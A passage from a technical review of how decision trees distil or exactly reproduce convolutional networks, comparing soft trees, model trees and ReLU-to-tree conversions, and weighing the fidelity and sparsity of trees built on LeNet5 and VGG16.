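Recent work on these larger networks mostly replaces the last layer with something other than a tree. *DINO-QPM* (2026) adds a classifier to a frozen DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without class labels. The classifier uses 50 features in total and five for each class, whereas an ordinary linear classifier on DINOv2 uses all 768 for every class. A compact version uses 40 in total and four per class. The model's explanations are much shorter than those of any oblique tree trained on LeNet5 or VGG16, but they list features for each class and don't give a sequence of decisions.

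*From Embeddings to Equations* (2025) also keeps its transformers, including DINOv2, frozen and evolves short arithmetic formulas that turn their features into class scores. It reports the size of each formula and the number of distinct features it uses, and concludes that simple formulas approximate the "decision geometry" with high fidelity. Fidelity means something different here than it does for a mimic tree, because DINOv2 learns without class labels and has no class predictions for a tree to reproduce until a researcher trains a classifier on its features.

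Like NBDT, NeSyViT changes the network to suit the explanation. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), it replaces a vision transformer's final layer with a trained, sparse layer of concepts whose outputs are close to 0 or 1. A rule-learning algorithm then derives logical rules from those outputs. Concepts are hard to locate in a transformer's original features, according to the review, because the network spreads information across them and combines all parts of the image. A sparse tree built on unmodified transformer features might therefore be less faithful than one built on VGG16's, but nobody seems to have tested this.

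Other researchers avoid the problem of naming nodes by choosing the meanings first. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) used GPT-4 to sort ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 61 broader categories, and trained a model with named concepts at both levels on features from a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. In *Decomposing Visual Classification* (2025), language models wrote trees of questions and a person corrected them. The tree for CIFAR-10 has 19 nodes and a depth of five, and a vision-language model answers each question. Every node in such a tree has a clear meaning, but the tree comes from the class descriptions and doesn't represent how the model would classify the image without it.

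A method for language models shows what the missing measurement could look like. *J-Miner* (2026) extracts rules from a text classifier using at most K of its internal variables, taken from layers up to a cutoff ℓ. For every pair of values, it fits a separate rule and measures

F(ℓ, K) = the share of test inputs on which the rule and the classifier make the same prediction.

The result is a grid that pairs each level of fidelity with the number of variables it required. For a tree on a ResNet, K could be the number of distinct features and ℓ the layer that supplies them. Each row would then show how quickly fidelity falls as the tree uses fewer features, and each column would show whether the same number of features gives higher fidelity when they come from layers near the end of the network.

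## Trees that stand for the whole network

A tree that takes a network's features as input leaves the convolutional layers unexplained, whether it was trained with TAO or derived from the last layer's weights by Wan and colleagues' method. If the tree tests pixels instead, every split refers directly to the image, but the tree must also replace the convolutional layers. Such a tree can be trained on the network's predictions or built by rewriting the network's weights as splits.

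### A soft tree on pixels

Frosst and Hinton used predictions to train a soft tree. At split i, an image x goes right with probability

pᵢ(x) = σ(β(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)),

and left with probability 1 − pᵢ(x). The list wᵢ has one weight per pixel, and β controls how sharp the decision is. If wᵢ·x + bᵢ = 1, for example, the probability of going right is 0.73 when β = 1 and 0.99 when β = 5.

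The probability of reaching leaf ℓ, written P^ℓ(x), is the product of the probabilities along its path. Each leaf has a list of class probabilities Q^ℓ, which training adjusts but which is then the same for every image. The loss for one image is

L(x) = −Σ_ℓ P^ℓ(x) Σ_k T_k log Q^ℓ_k,

where T_k is the target probability of class k. (The published formula has an extra logarithm, which would apply to a negative number, but the text around it describes this version.)

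Suppose an image of a 3 reaches one leaf with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. The first leaf assigns a probability of 0.9 to the digit 3, and the second assigns 0.3. If the target is simply "3", the loss is 0.8 × 0.105 + 0.2 × 1.204 = 0.325. About three-quarters of this comes from the second leaf. Training can reduce the loss by sending the image to that leaf less often or by raising the leaf's probability for 3.

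Early in training, a split can start sending almost every image the same way. The sigmoid σ is nearly flat there, so the gradient is close to zero and the split gets stuck. To prevent this, Frosst and Hinton add a penalty for unbalanced splits:

C = −γ Σᵢ [0.5 log qᵢ + 0.5 log(1 − qᵢ)],

where γ is the strength of the penalty and qᵢ is the average probability of going right at split i, with each image weighted by its probability of reaching that split. An even split adds 0.69γ, a 90:10 split adds 1.20γ and a 99:1 split adds 2.31γ.

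An uneven split may be right lower in the tree, where a node may have to separate only two classes of different sizes. Frosst and Hinton therefore halved γ at each level. They also averaged qᵢ over more batches of images at the lower splits, because few images in each batch are likely to reach those splits.

### What the network's predictions add

Frosst and Hinton tested trees of depth 8, with 255 splits and 256 leaves, on MNIST. The teacher was a network with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer before its output. Its class probabilities, combined with the true labels, served as the targets for one of the trees:

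| Classifier | Test accuracy | Test images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.21% | 79 |
| Soft tree trained on the network's outputs and the true labels | 96.76% | 324 |
| Soft tree trained on the true labels alone | 94.45% | 555 |

Training the tree on the network's outputs removed 42% of the tree's errors and closed about half the accuracy gap between the tree and the network. Frosst and Hinton attribute the low accuracy of trees partly to overfitting, because only a small fraction of the training images reaches each of the lower splits. A teacher network's probabilities provide more information about each of those images than a single label.

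Training the tree better can achieve much of the same improvement without a teacher. The hard trees of height 8 from TAO and DTSemNet, which had no teacher, fell between these two soft trees in accuracy. The teacher also helped less on a data set of letters described by numerical attributes, where an ensemble of networks with 95.9% accuracy raised a soft tree's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, closing about a sixth of the gap to the ensemble.

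Frosst and Hinton don't report fidelity, but the error rates on MNIST imply that the distilled tree agrees with the network on between 95.97% and 97.55% of the test images. The lowest possible agreement for the small tree that Hada and colleagues trained on LeNet5's features is slightly above that range, though the two trees had different teachers.

### Every pixel at every split

The loss does not penalize the weights, so training does not set them to zero, and every split uses all 784 pixels. The whole tree has about 200,000 pixel weights, and a path through eight splits has 6,272.

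A sparsity penalty would make the splits use fewer pixels but would probably reduce accuracy considerably, because a split on pixels needs nonzero weights wherever a stroke might appear.

The dense weights are easier to read than one might expect from their number, because a person can view them as a picture. In a tree of depth 4, Frosst and Hinton found a split that separates 3s from 8s based on the ink in the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. Viewing the weights this way works well on MNIST, where the digits are centred and similar in size. Frosst and Hinton did not try photographs. On the colour photographs that Hada and colleagues used for VGG16, each split would have 12,288 weights and the objects would vary in position, so the pictures would probably be much harder to interpret.

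### Reading only the likeliest path

A soft tree can make its prediction from the average of all its leaves or from the single leaf with the highest path probability. Frosst and Hinton found the average only slightly more accurate, and explaining an averaged prediction requires all 255 of the tree's filters. They therefore used the most probable leaf for their results, so each prediction can be explained with eight filters and the direction taken at each.

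But those eight filters don't fully explain why that leaf was the most likely. Suppose the root sends an image to the right with probability 0.55, and the next split on that side is even, so each leaf there has a probability of 0.275. On the left, the next split sends the image to one leaf with probability 0.9, so that leaf has a probability of 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405. The most likely leaf is then on the left, although the root gives the right side a higher probability. Someone who reads only the path to that leaf would not see the even split on the right that caused this.

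The most likely leaf can also have a fairly low probability. If a path has eight splits and each is taken with probability 0.9, the leaf at the end has a probability of only 0.43. Increasing β makes such cases rarer. Frosst and Hinton don't report the typical probability of the chosen leaf, so it is hard to know how much a single path leaves out.

### Approximating a network by linear pieces

Each leaf of a soft tree gives fixed class probabilities. A model tree has a linear function in each leaf instead, so a single leaf can follow a gradual change in a network's output. *Convolutional Model Trees* (Armstrong, Li and Xu, 2025) describes how to build such trees on pixels and proposes using them to distil convolutional networks.

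The method starts with all the training images in one block and fits a linear function of the pixels to the desired output. If the root-mean-square error is below a chosen limit ε, that function becomes a leaf. Otherwise, its coefficients become the weights of an oblique split through the middle of the block, and the method repeats these steps on each side.

The method can also smooth the coefficients by spreading each one over neighbouring pixels, so a small shift in the image changes the result less. With a symmetric smoothing kernel, this gives the same weighted sum as smoothing the image but adds no computation after training. Unlike a convolutional network, the tree doesn't learn a set of filters.

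An oblique cut does not always make a block smaller in the way the method needs. Cutting a square along its diagonal produces two triangles, but the smallest upright rectangle around each is still the original square. Armstrong and colleagues therefore propose a constraint on the weights:

Σ_{i≠k} |wᵢ|hᵢ ≤ τ|w_k|h_k,

where hᵢ is half the range of pixel i within the block, k is the pixel with the largest |wᵢ|hᵢ, and τ is a number between 0 and 1. With τ = 0.7, each cut shortens the block's range along pixel k by at least 15%.

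They prove that, with unlimited samples of a smooth function and enough of these cuts, the tree's error falls below ε. Distillation can supply the samples, because a network can label as many artificial images as the researcher wants. But the theorem doesn't limit the size of the tree. Even if every cut exactly halved the range of one pixel, halving all 784 ranges would take 784 cuts on every path and produce 2⁷⁸⁴ leaves. A practical tree would need linear functions that fit well over much larger blocks.

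Armstrong and colleagues want to use the leaves to check how a network behaves between its training images, since an unusually large coefficient could reveal a sudden jump in the output that a test set missed. This is a sensible use, but the stopping rule limits only the average error on the sampled images, so a narrow peak between samples could still go undetected.

They call their work an "ideas" paper, and they did not distil a network. *Rotation-Robust Regression with Convolutional Model Trees* (Li, Armstrong and Xu, 2026) reports the experiments, in which the trees were trained on MNIST labels. The forests have three trees of depth at most 6, and all results come from one random seed. The best version, whose splits each used at most 256 of the 784 pixels, classified 92.87% of upright digits correctly, against 84.61% for a single linear model. Its accuracy fell to 76–78% when the digits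 were rotated by 20 degrees and to below 19% at 60 degrees.

Adding the constraint to trees with smoothed coefficients raised accuracy from 88.23% to 92.42%. This is surprising because, with τ = 0.7, a single pixel must account for at least 59% of the sum of |wᵢ|hᵢ, which makes the splits almost axis-aligned. The constraint probably helped by producing larger trees. Training time rose from 2.5 to 44 seconds, which Li and colleagues attribute to the method accepting more splits. None of these results shows how closely such a tree could match a convolutional network.

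### Converting a ReLU network exactly

In *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, Aytekin (2022) criticises distillation for producing only an approximation of the network, and shows how to convert the network's weights directly into a tree with identical outputs.

A ReLU unit is on when its weighted sum is positive. The activation pattern records which units are on and which are off. For a given pattern, the network computes only weighted sums, so the class scores are linear functions of the pixels. A tree can find the pattern by testing the units layer by layer, and each leaf can hold the linear functions for its pattern.

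Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, give an example with two inputs and two hidden units, where the second unit receives the inputs as well as the first unit's output. If s₁ and s₂ are the units' weighted sums and a₁ and a₂ their outputs, then

s₁ = x₁ − x₂ + 1 and a₁ = max(0, s₁),
s₂ = −4x₁ + x₂ + 4 + 4a₁ and a₂ = max(0, s₂).

The root of the tree tests whether s₁ is positive. If it isn't, a₁ is zero and the second test is −4x₁ + x₂ + 4 > 0. If it is, replacing a₁ with x₁ − x₂ + 1 turns the second test into −3x₂ + 8 > 0. Both are ordinary oblique splits on the inputs. If the network's output is, say, y = a₁ + a₂ − 3, the four leaves are:

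| First unit | Second test | Second unit | Output y at the leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | −3x₂ + 8 > 0 | on | x₁ − 4x₂ + 6 |
| on | −3x₂ + 8 > 0 | off | x₁ − x₂ − 2 |
| off | −4x₁ + x₂ + 4 > 0 | on | −4x₁ + x₂ + 1 |
| off | −4x₁ + x₂ + 4 > 0 | off | −3 |

For the input (1, 1), the network computes a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 5, so y = 3. In the tree, this input reaches the leaf where both units are on, which gives 1 − 4 + 6 = 3. If a positive y means class A, one more oblique split at each leaf turns the output into a label. With ten classes, each leaf compares ten linear functions.

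The two tests for the second unit differ by 4(x₁ − x₂ + 1), four times the sum tested at the root. Lee and Jaakkola prove that, in general, the weights at any two splits of the same depth differ only by a combination of weights from splits above them. The tree therefore has exponentially many splits but contains no more information than the network. It lists the network's calculations for every possible activation pattern without simplifying them.

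Lee and Jaakkola trained new networks rather than converting existing ones. Each network's output is constant within each activation pattern, which makes the network equivalent to a hard oblique tree. These networks were more accurate than TAO trees on four molecular classification datasets, but Lee and Jaakkola did not test them on images.

*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that fully connected ReLU networks with one output can be converted exactly into oblique decision trees. Aytekin extends the conversion to convolutional layers, skip connections and normalization. It also works in principle for smooth activation functions, but a single unit would need infinitely many branches.

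### From two units to LeNet5

Each additional ReLU unit doubles the number of possible leaves. Ten units allow 1,024 leaves, and a layer of 64 allows 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion, which Aytekin calls intractable.

Each position of each filter in a convolutional layer counts as a separate unit. The LeNet5 that Hada and colleagues trained has 20 × 24 × 24 = 11,520 units in its first layer, 50 × 8 × 8 = 3,200 in its second and 500 in its fully connected hidden layer. These 15,220 units give 2¹⁵²²⁰ possible leaves, a number with 4,582 digits. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) converts max pooling into comparisons between pairs of values, which would add six tests for each 2 × 2 window, or 22,080 in total for LeNet5.

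Many of the possible leaves are unreachable because the tests leading to them contradict each other. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute y = x², and removing contradictory paths from its tree reduced 16 leaves to five. For instance, if x < −1.16, the tree doesn't need to test whether x < 0.32. But that network has only one input, so all the tree's tests concern the same number.

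Tests on separate regions of an image don't contradict each other. LeNet5's first filters cover 5 × 5 pixels, and 25 such patches fit into a 28 × 28 image without overlapping. Suppose the pixel values in a patch can produce just ten on-off combinations of the 20 filters. Since the patches can vary independently, the first layer alone would have at least 10²⁵ reachable patterns, so removing every impossible path would still leave far too many.

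Monke and colleagues avoid this problem with RENTT, which builds only the paths that images in a given data set follow. For MNIST's training set, the tree would have at most 60,000 leaves and would match the network exactly on those images. But the tree has no path for a new image that produces a new activation pattern, and Monke and colleagues acknowledge that the missing path would have to come from the original network's weights. With 15,220 units, nearly every image probably has its own pattern, so the tree would be little more than a list of training images. They note that removing only the impossible paths would keep the tree exact on new inputs but take much more time and memory.

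RENTT is far more efficient than an earlier algorithm, but Monke and colleagues estimate that a network with 10,000 hidden units would need between 31 and 630 gigabytes of memory. They extrapolated this from networks trained on small tables of data, such as measurements of iris flowers. Their code handles only fully connected networks, so they give the mathematics for convolutional networks but do not test it.

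Even one complete path through the tree for LeNet5 is too long for a person to read. The test for a unit in the first layer uses 25 pixels, one in the second layer uses up to 196, and one in the fully connected hidden layer uses up to 784. The tests on a path cover all 15,220 units and can contain as many as 1.3 million weights in total, about three times the number of parameters in the network.

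Monke and colleagues agree that the converted trees are too complex to understand directly. They explain a prediction using only the linear function at the leaf the image reaches, multiplying each input by its weight to get that input's contribution to the class score. This describes the network's calculation for that image exactly, apart from a constant term. But the weights are the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels, which ordinary backpropagation can calculate without building a tree.

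## Comparing fidelity and sparsity between small and large networks

An exact conversion of a network has perfect fidelity, but the tree is far too large to read. Smaller trees may disagree with their networks, and it would be useful to know whether they disagree more when the network is larger. The table below lists the main cases. Its last column gives the range of test fidelity allowed by the error rates of the tree and the network, because nobody reports measured fidelity for any of these trees.

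| Network and data | Classes | Features available | Used by the tree | Nodes | Network error | Tree error | Possible fidelity (not measured) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, MNIST | 10 | 800 | 505 features | 27 | 0.61% | 1.67% | 97.7–98.9% |
| LeNet-5, Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 400 | 1,298 weights | 23 | about 10.7% | 11.7% | about 78–99% |
| VGG16, ImageNet subset, λ = 1 | 16 | 8,192 | 1,366 features | 39 | 6.79% | 7.91% | 85.3–98.9% |
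| VGG16, ImageNet subset, λ = 33 | 16 | 8,192 | 408 features | 31 | 6.79% | 9.56% | 83.7–97.2% |
| Three VGGs, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1,536 | not reported | usually 15 or fewer | 6.41% (best one) | 5.60% | 88.0–99.2% (with the best one) |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1,000 | 512 | all, at most splits | 1,999 | 39.24% | 38.74% | 22.0–99.5% |
| Convolutional network, MNIST, soft tree | 10 | 784 pixels | all, at every split | 511 | 0.79% | 3.24% | 96.0–97.6% |

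Only the first four rows describe sparse trees that replace the final layers of an existing network. Zharmagambetov and Carreira-Perpiñán built the tree on three VGGs to be more accurate than those networks, the ResNet18 tree in *NBDT* belongs to a retrained network, and Frosst and Hinton's soft tree replaces a whole network. A comparison of small and large networks can therefore use only two LeNets and one VGG16.

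### Similar gaps in error, different uncertainty

Judged by the gap in test error, the trees for LeNet5 on MNIST and for VGG16 with λ = 1 are about equally close to their networks, at 1.06 and 1.12 percentage points. But LeNet5 and its tree disagree on between 1.06% and 2.28% of test images, while VGG16 and its tree disagree on between 1.12% and 14.70%. If a and b are the two error rates, the width of the range is

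(a + b) − |a − b| = 2 min(a, b).

The uncertainty is therefore twice the smaller error rate, no matter how close the two rates are. It is 1.2 points for LeNet5 and 13.6 points for VGG16.

The size of the network doesn't explain this difference. LeNet-5 is much smaller than VGG16, but its range on Fashion-MNIST is about 21 points wide because clothes are harder to classify than digits. A VGG16 trained on MNIST would probably have a range as narrow as LeNet-5's on that dataset.

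The two gaps may also be nearly equal by coincidence. VGG16's gap is 36 of 3,200 test images. If the network and the tree shared no errors, the standard deviation of that difference would be about √470, or 22 images (0.68 percentage points). For LeNet5, the same calculation gives 15 of 10,000 images (0.15 points). The gaps differ greatly as ratios, since the LeNet5 tree makes 2.7 times as many errors as its network and the VGG16 tree makes 1.2 times as many.

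The confusion matrices that Hada and colleagues plot somewhat narrow the range of possible fidelity for VGG16. They see a clean diagonal line in the grid of the network's predictions against the tree's. If the tree regularly labelled huskies as wolves when the network did not, a cell off the diagonal would stand out. But the grid of true labels against the network's predictions looks equally clean, and VGG16 misclassifies 6.79% of those images. A disagreement of about 7%, spread over many pairs of classes, would therefore be too faint to see. The grids make a disagreement near 14.7% unlikely but are too coarse to tell 2% from 7%. The counts behind the network-against-tree grid would give the exact fidelity, which is the sum of the diagonal counts divided by the number of images.

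### Which tree is sparser?

The VGG16 tree with λ = 1 uses 17% of its features and the LeNet5 tree uses 63%, but the VGG16 tree uses 2.7 times as many in number. Other ways of counting give different answers again:

| Measure | LeNet5, λ = 20 | VGG16, λ = 1 | VGG16, λ = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct features | 505 | 1,366 | 408 |
| Share of available features | 63% | 17% | 5% |
| Features per class | 51 | 85 | 26 |
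| Average weights per split, at least | 39 | 72 | 27 |
| Leaves beyond one per class | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Whole feature maps used (possible range) | 32–50 of 50 | 86–512 of 512 | 26–408 of 512 |
| λ/N | 0.00033 | 0.00006 | 0.0021 |

The share of features a tree uses depends heavily on how redundant the features are. If someone added an exact copy of each of LeNet5's 800 features, the same tree would use 32% of them instead of 63%, but it would be no easier to read. VGG16 may already have near-copies, since all 16 positions in each of its maps can respond to the whole image. The number of features or weights is therefore a better measure of how hard a tree is to read, while the share is more useful for judging how much of z the tree can ignore.

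Hada and colleagues don't report how many whole feature maps their trees use, so the table gives only the limits that follow from 16 positions per map. The difference between 86 maps and 512 matters because a filter is irrelevant to the tree only if the tree ignores every position in its map. Counting maps would also allow a fairer comparison between VGG16 and a ResNet18, because each of the ResNet18's 512 features is the average of a whole map.

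The two trees also had different penalties. At the root, which all N training images reach, the effective penalty λ/N is 20/60,000 for LeNet5 and 1/16,000 for VGG16. LeNet5's penalty is about five times as strong, yet its tree used a larger share of the features. To match LeNet5's penalty, VGG16 would need λ ≈ 5.3. That tree would probably use between 408 and 1,366 features, which could be more or fewer than LeNet5's 505. The LeNet5 tree with λ = 5 has an effective penalty of 0.00008, closer to the chosen VGG16 tree's 0.00006, but its feature count is missing.

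Even with equal values of λ/N, the penalties would be comparable only if the two networks' features had similar magnitudes. If every feature doubled, a split could halve its weights and still send each image to the same child node as before, halving the penalty. VGG16 normalises the values in its convolutional layers before each ReLU and LeNet5 does not, so there is little reason to expect their features to have the same scale.

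Hada and colleagues also picked both trees by hand. Compared with the most accurate tree for each network, they accepted 0.21 points more test error on LeNet5 (14% more errors) and 0.28 points more on VGG16 (4% more errors). If they had accepted 14% more errors on VGG16 too, they could have chosen a tree with up to 8.7% error, which would probably have used fewer than 1,366 features. They set no fixed limit on this loss, so the published feature counts partly reflect how much accuracy they chose to give up on each network.

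### Everything changes at once

Network size is only one of many differences between the three networks:

| | LeNet5, MNIST | LeNet-5, Fashion-MNIST | VGG16, ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers before z | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Fully connected layers in g | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Images | 28 × 28, grey | 28 × 28, grey | 64 × 64, colour |
| Training images per class | 6,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 |
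| Training images per feature | 75 | 150 | 2 |
| Labels used to train the tree | true labels | network's predictions | true labels |
| Penalty on the weights | same λ at every split | grows with the images at a split | same λ at every split |

There are only three cases, and they differ in too many ways to attribute the results to any one difference. For example, the VGG16 tree with λ = 1 fits its training images perfectly, while the LeNet5 tree with λ = 20 doesn't. This might be because VGG16's features are better, but the VGG16 tree also had far fewer images to fit per feature and a weaker penalty.

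MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are the most similar pair. The Fashion-MNIST tree averages 118 weights per split, and one split uses 219 of the 400 features, so the whole tree uses at least 55% of them. The only available figure for the MNIST tree is lower, an average of at least 39 features per split. We would expect this difference if classes that look alike need more features to separate, whatever the size of the network. The evidence is weak, though, because the true MNIST average could be higher and the penalties differ. The Fashion-MNIST penalty is three times as strong as the MNIST penalty at the root, but weaker at splits that fewer than 20,000 images reach.

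Differing accounts of the training labels further complicate the comparison. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán describe the earlier work as training on the network's outputs, but Hada and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they used the true labels. The choice of labels hardly matters for VGG16 but could noticeably change the Fashion-MNIST tree.

### Fidelity when researchers measure it

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* directly measures how often a student network agrees with its teacher. On MNIST, a LeNet-5 learned from the predictions of another LeNet-5, which had been trained on only 200 digits and was about 85% accurate. With enough extra images of characters to learn from, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images. But on CIFAR-100, agreement stayed below 80% when a ResNet-56 learned from another ResNet-56, and did not exceed 85% when a VGG-16 learned from an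 ensemble of five VGG-16s.

The task changed along with the network here too, so this result doesn't show on its own that larger networks are harder to mimic. Doubling a student's depth raised agreement by only two or three points, so limited capacity was not the main obstacle.

Yaşar (2026) provides a better test of size in *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness*, keeping the data set and training procedure fixed. He distilled ResNets with 34 to 101 layers into ResNets with 18 or 34 layers on CIFAR-10, with two methods and five runs of each. Agreement was between 95.3% and 95.5% in all eight combinations. For the 34-layer student, increasing the teacher from 23.5 million to 42.5 million parameters made almost no difference. However, the teachers were equally accurate, and the students were large networks with no sparsity penalty. The result suggests that a larger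 teacher need not in itself reduce fidelity, but a small tree might respond differently.

Measured results also show where disagreement tends to fall within the range that the error rates allow. The first row below is one of the small trees that Craven and Shavlik extracted in the 1990s:

| Teacher and student | Task | Errors | Possible disagreement | Measured disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
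| Small network and tree | heart disease | 15.5%, 18.2% | 2.7–33.7% | 5.9% |
| ResNet-50 and ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 25.2%, 24.7% | 0.5–49.9% | 14.5% |
| ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 4.64%, 5.05% | 0.4–9.7% | 4.5% |
| ResNet-101 and ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 4.63%, 4.74% | 0.1–9.4% | 4.5% |

In the ImageNet row, which comes from *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, the two accuracies differ by only half a point, but the networks disagree on one image in seven. The measured values lie about 10% to 50% of the way up their ranges. If the same held for VGG16, the tree would disagree with the network on roughly 2.5% to 8% of test images. This is only a guess, and it may be too pessimistic, because the student networks learned their own features from pixels, whereas the tree uses g's features and so should share more of its mistakes.

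*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) and *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) both warn against judging distillation by the student's accuracy alone. Expecting a tree to mimic a network well because their errors are close is a judgement of this kind. However, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* finds that fidelity and accuracy improve together when training sets are small.

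### Agreement needs a baseline

Two models can agree on a high percentage of inputs simply because both are accurate. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* gives the example of three models that did not learn from each other and have accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The 95% model can agree with the 55% model on at most 60% of inputs, but it must agree with the 75% model on at least 70%.

The same problem affects comparisons between the trees. If the network and the tree made their errors independently, they would agree on about 86% of images for VGG16 and 97.7% for LeNet5. A fidelity of 95% would be well above this baseline for VGG16 but impossibly low for LeNet5. A more informative measure would be how many of the network's errors the tree repeats with the same wrong class, out of 217 for VGG16 and 61 for LeNet5.

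Comparing distilled students with suitable controls shows how much agreement distillation adds. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) reports such a comparison, apparently for a ResNet18 student and a ResNet50 teacher on ImageNet. The student trained without distillation disagreed with the teacher on 26.4% of images, and the best distilled student disagreed on 23.5%. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, students distilled from a different teacher often agreed with a given teacher nearly as much as that teacher's own students did.

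Distillation can have a larger effect on the probabilities that a student assigns. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), where the task is to classify sprays of particles from collisions, distillation brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's in all 30 pairs of models. Where a student trained alone did better than the teacher, distillation pulled it towards the teacher's mistakes. This is a drawback for someone who wants an accurate classifier, but it is the right behaviour for a student meant to mimic its teacher.

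A tree may also disagree with its network for a different reason than a student network does. A ResNet-20 trained to copy a network with the same architecture still disagreed with it on about 17% of the training images after 5,000 passes, so the training algorithm failed to find a match that certainly existed. The VGG16 tree with λ = 1 agrees with its network on 99.8% of the training images. Most of its disagreements must therefore occur on new images, and training it on more photographs labelled by g might reduce them.

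### An experiment that isolates architecture

The simplest addition to the experiments by Hada and colleagues would be to swap the data sets, training VGG16 on MNIST and LeNet5 on the sixteen ImageNet classes. If the trees' fidelity and size followed the data set rather than the network, the task would be the more likely explanation. But LeNet5 would probably classify photographs much less accurately than VGG16, and that difference would itself affect how often each tree agrees with its network.

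Networks from one family would be easier to match. The VGG13 and VGG16 that Zharmagambetov and Carreira-Perpiñán trained on CIFAR-10 have test errors of 6.48% and 6.41%, although VGG13 has 9.4 million parameters and VGG16 has 14.7 million. Both pass 512 features to the final layer. A researcher could add the same two fully connected layers to each network, so that the tree replaces more than a linear classifier. They could also train several copies of each from different random initializations. VGG19, with 20 million parameters and an error of 6.35%, could extend the comparison.

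The trees should then learn from g's predictions, with the same starting depth and the same series of λ values. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation would make the penalties comparable without making any feature negative. For every tree, the researcher would record the fidelity and the number of distinct features and nonzero weights. Each feature here represents a whole map, so the number of features would also be the number of maps. The main result would be a curve for each network showing the fidelity its trees reach with 20, 50 or 100 features, which avoids having to pick a single tree by hand.

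If a single tree is needed for each network, it should be chosen on validation images by a fixed rule, such as taking the tree that reaches 98% fidelity with the fewest features. The first version of Yaşar's paper instead chose settings on the test set and found one distillation method consistently ahead of the other. When he used validation images and five runs, that conclusion reversed and the gains shrank.

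The experiment also needs a control for agreement that arises only because the network and the tree are both accurate. One such control compares each network's predictions with those of its own tree and of a tree trained on another copy of the same architecture, using that copy's features. If both trees agree with the network equally often, its own tree has captured little that is specific to that network. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of a fidelity near 95% is about 0.2 points, so fidelity will probably vary more between copies than with the choice of test images.

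If the deeper networks consistently needed more features for the same fidelity, depth or size would be the likely cause, since the task, the number of available features and the accuracy would be nearly the same. A separate series could keep the VGG16 design and use 10, 20, 50 and all 100 classes of CIFAR-100, with the same number of images per class.
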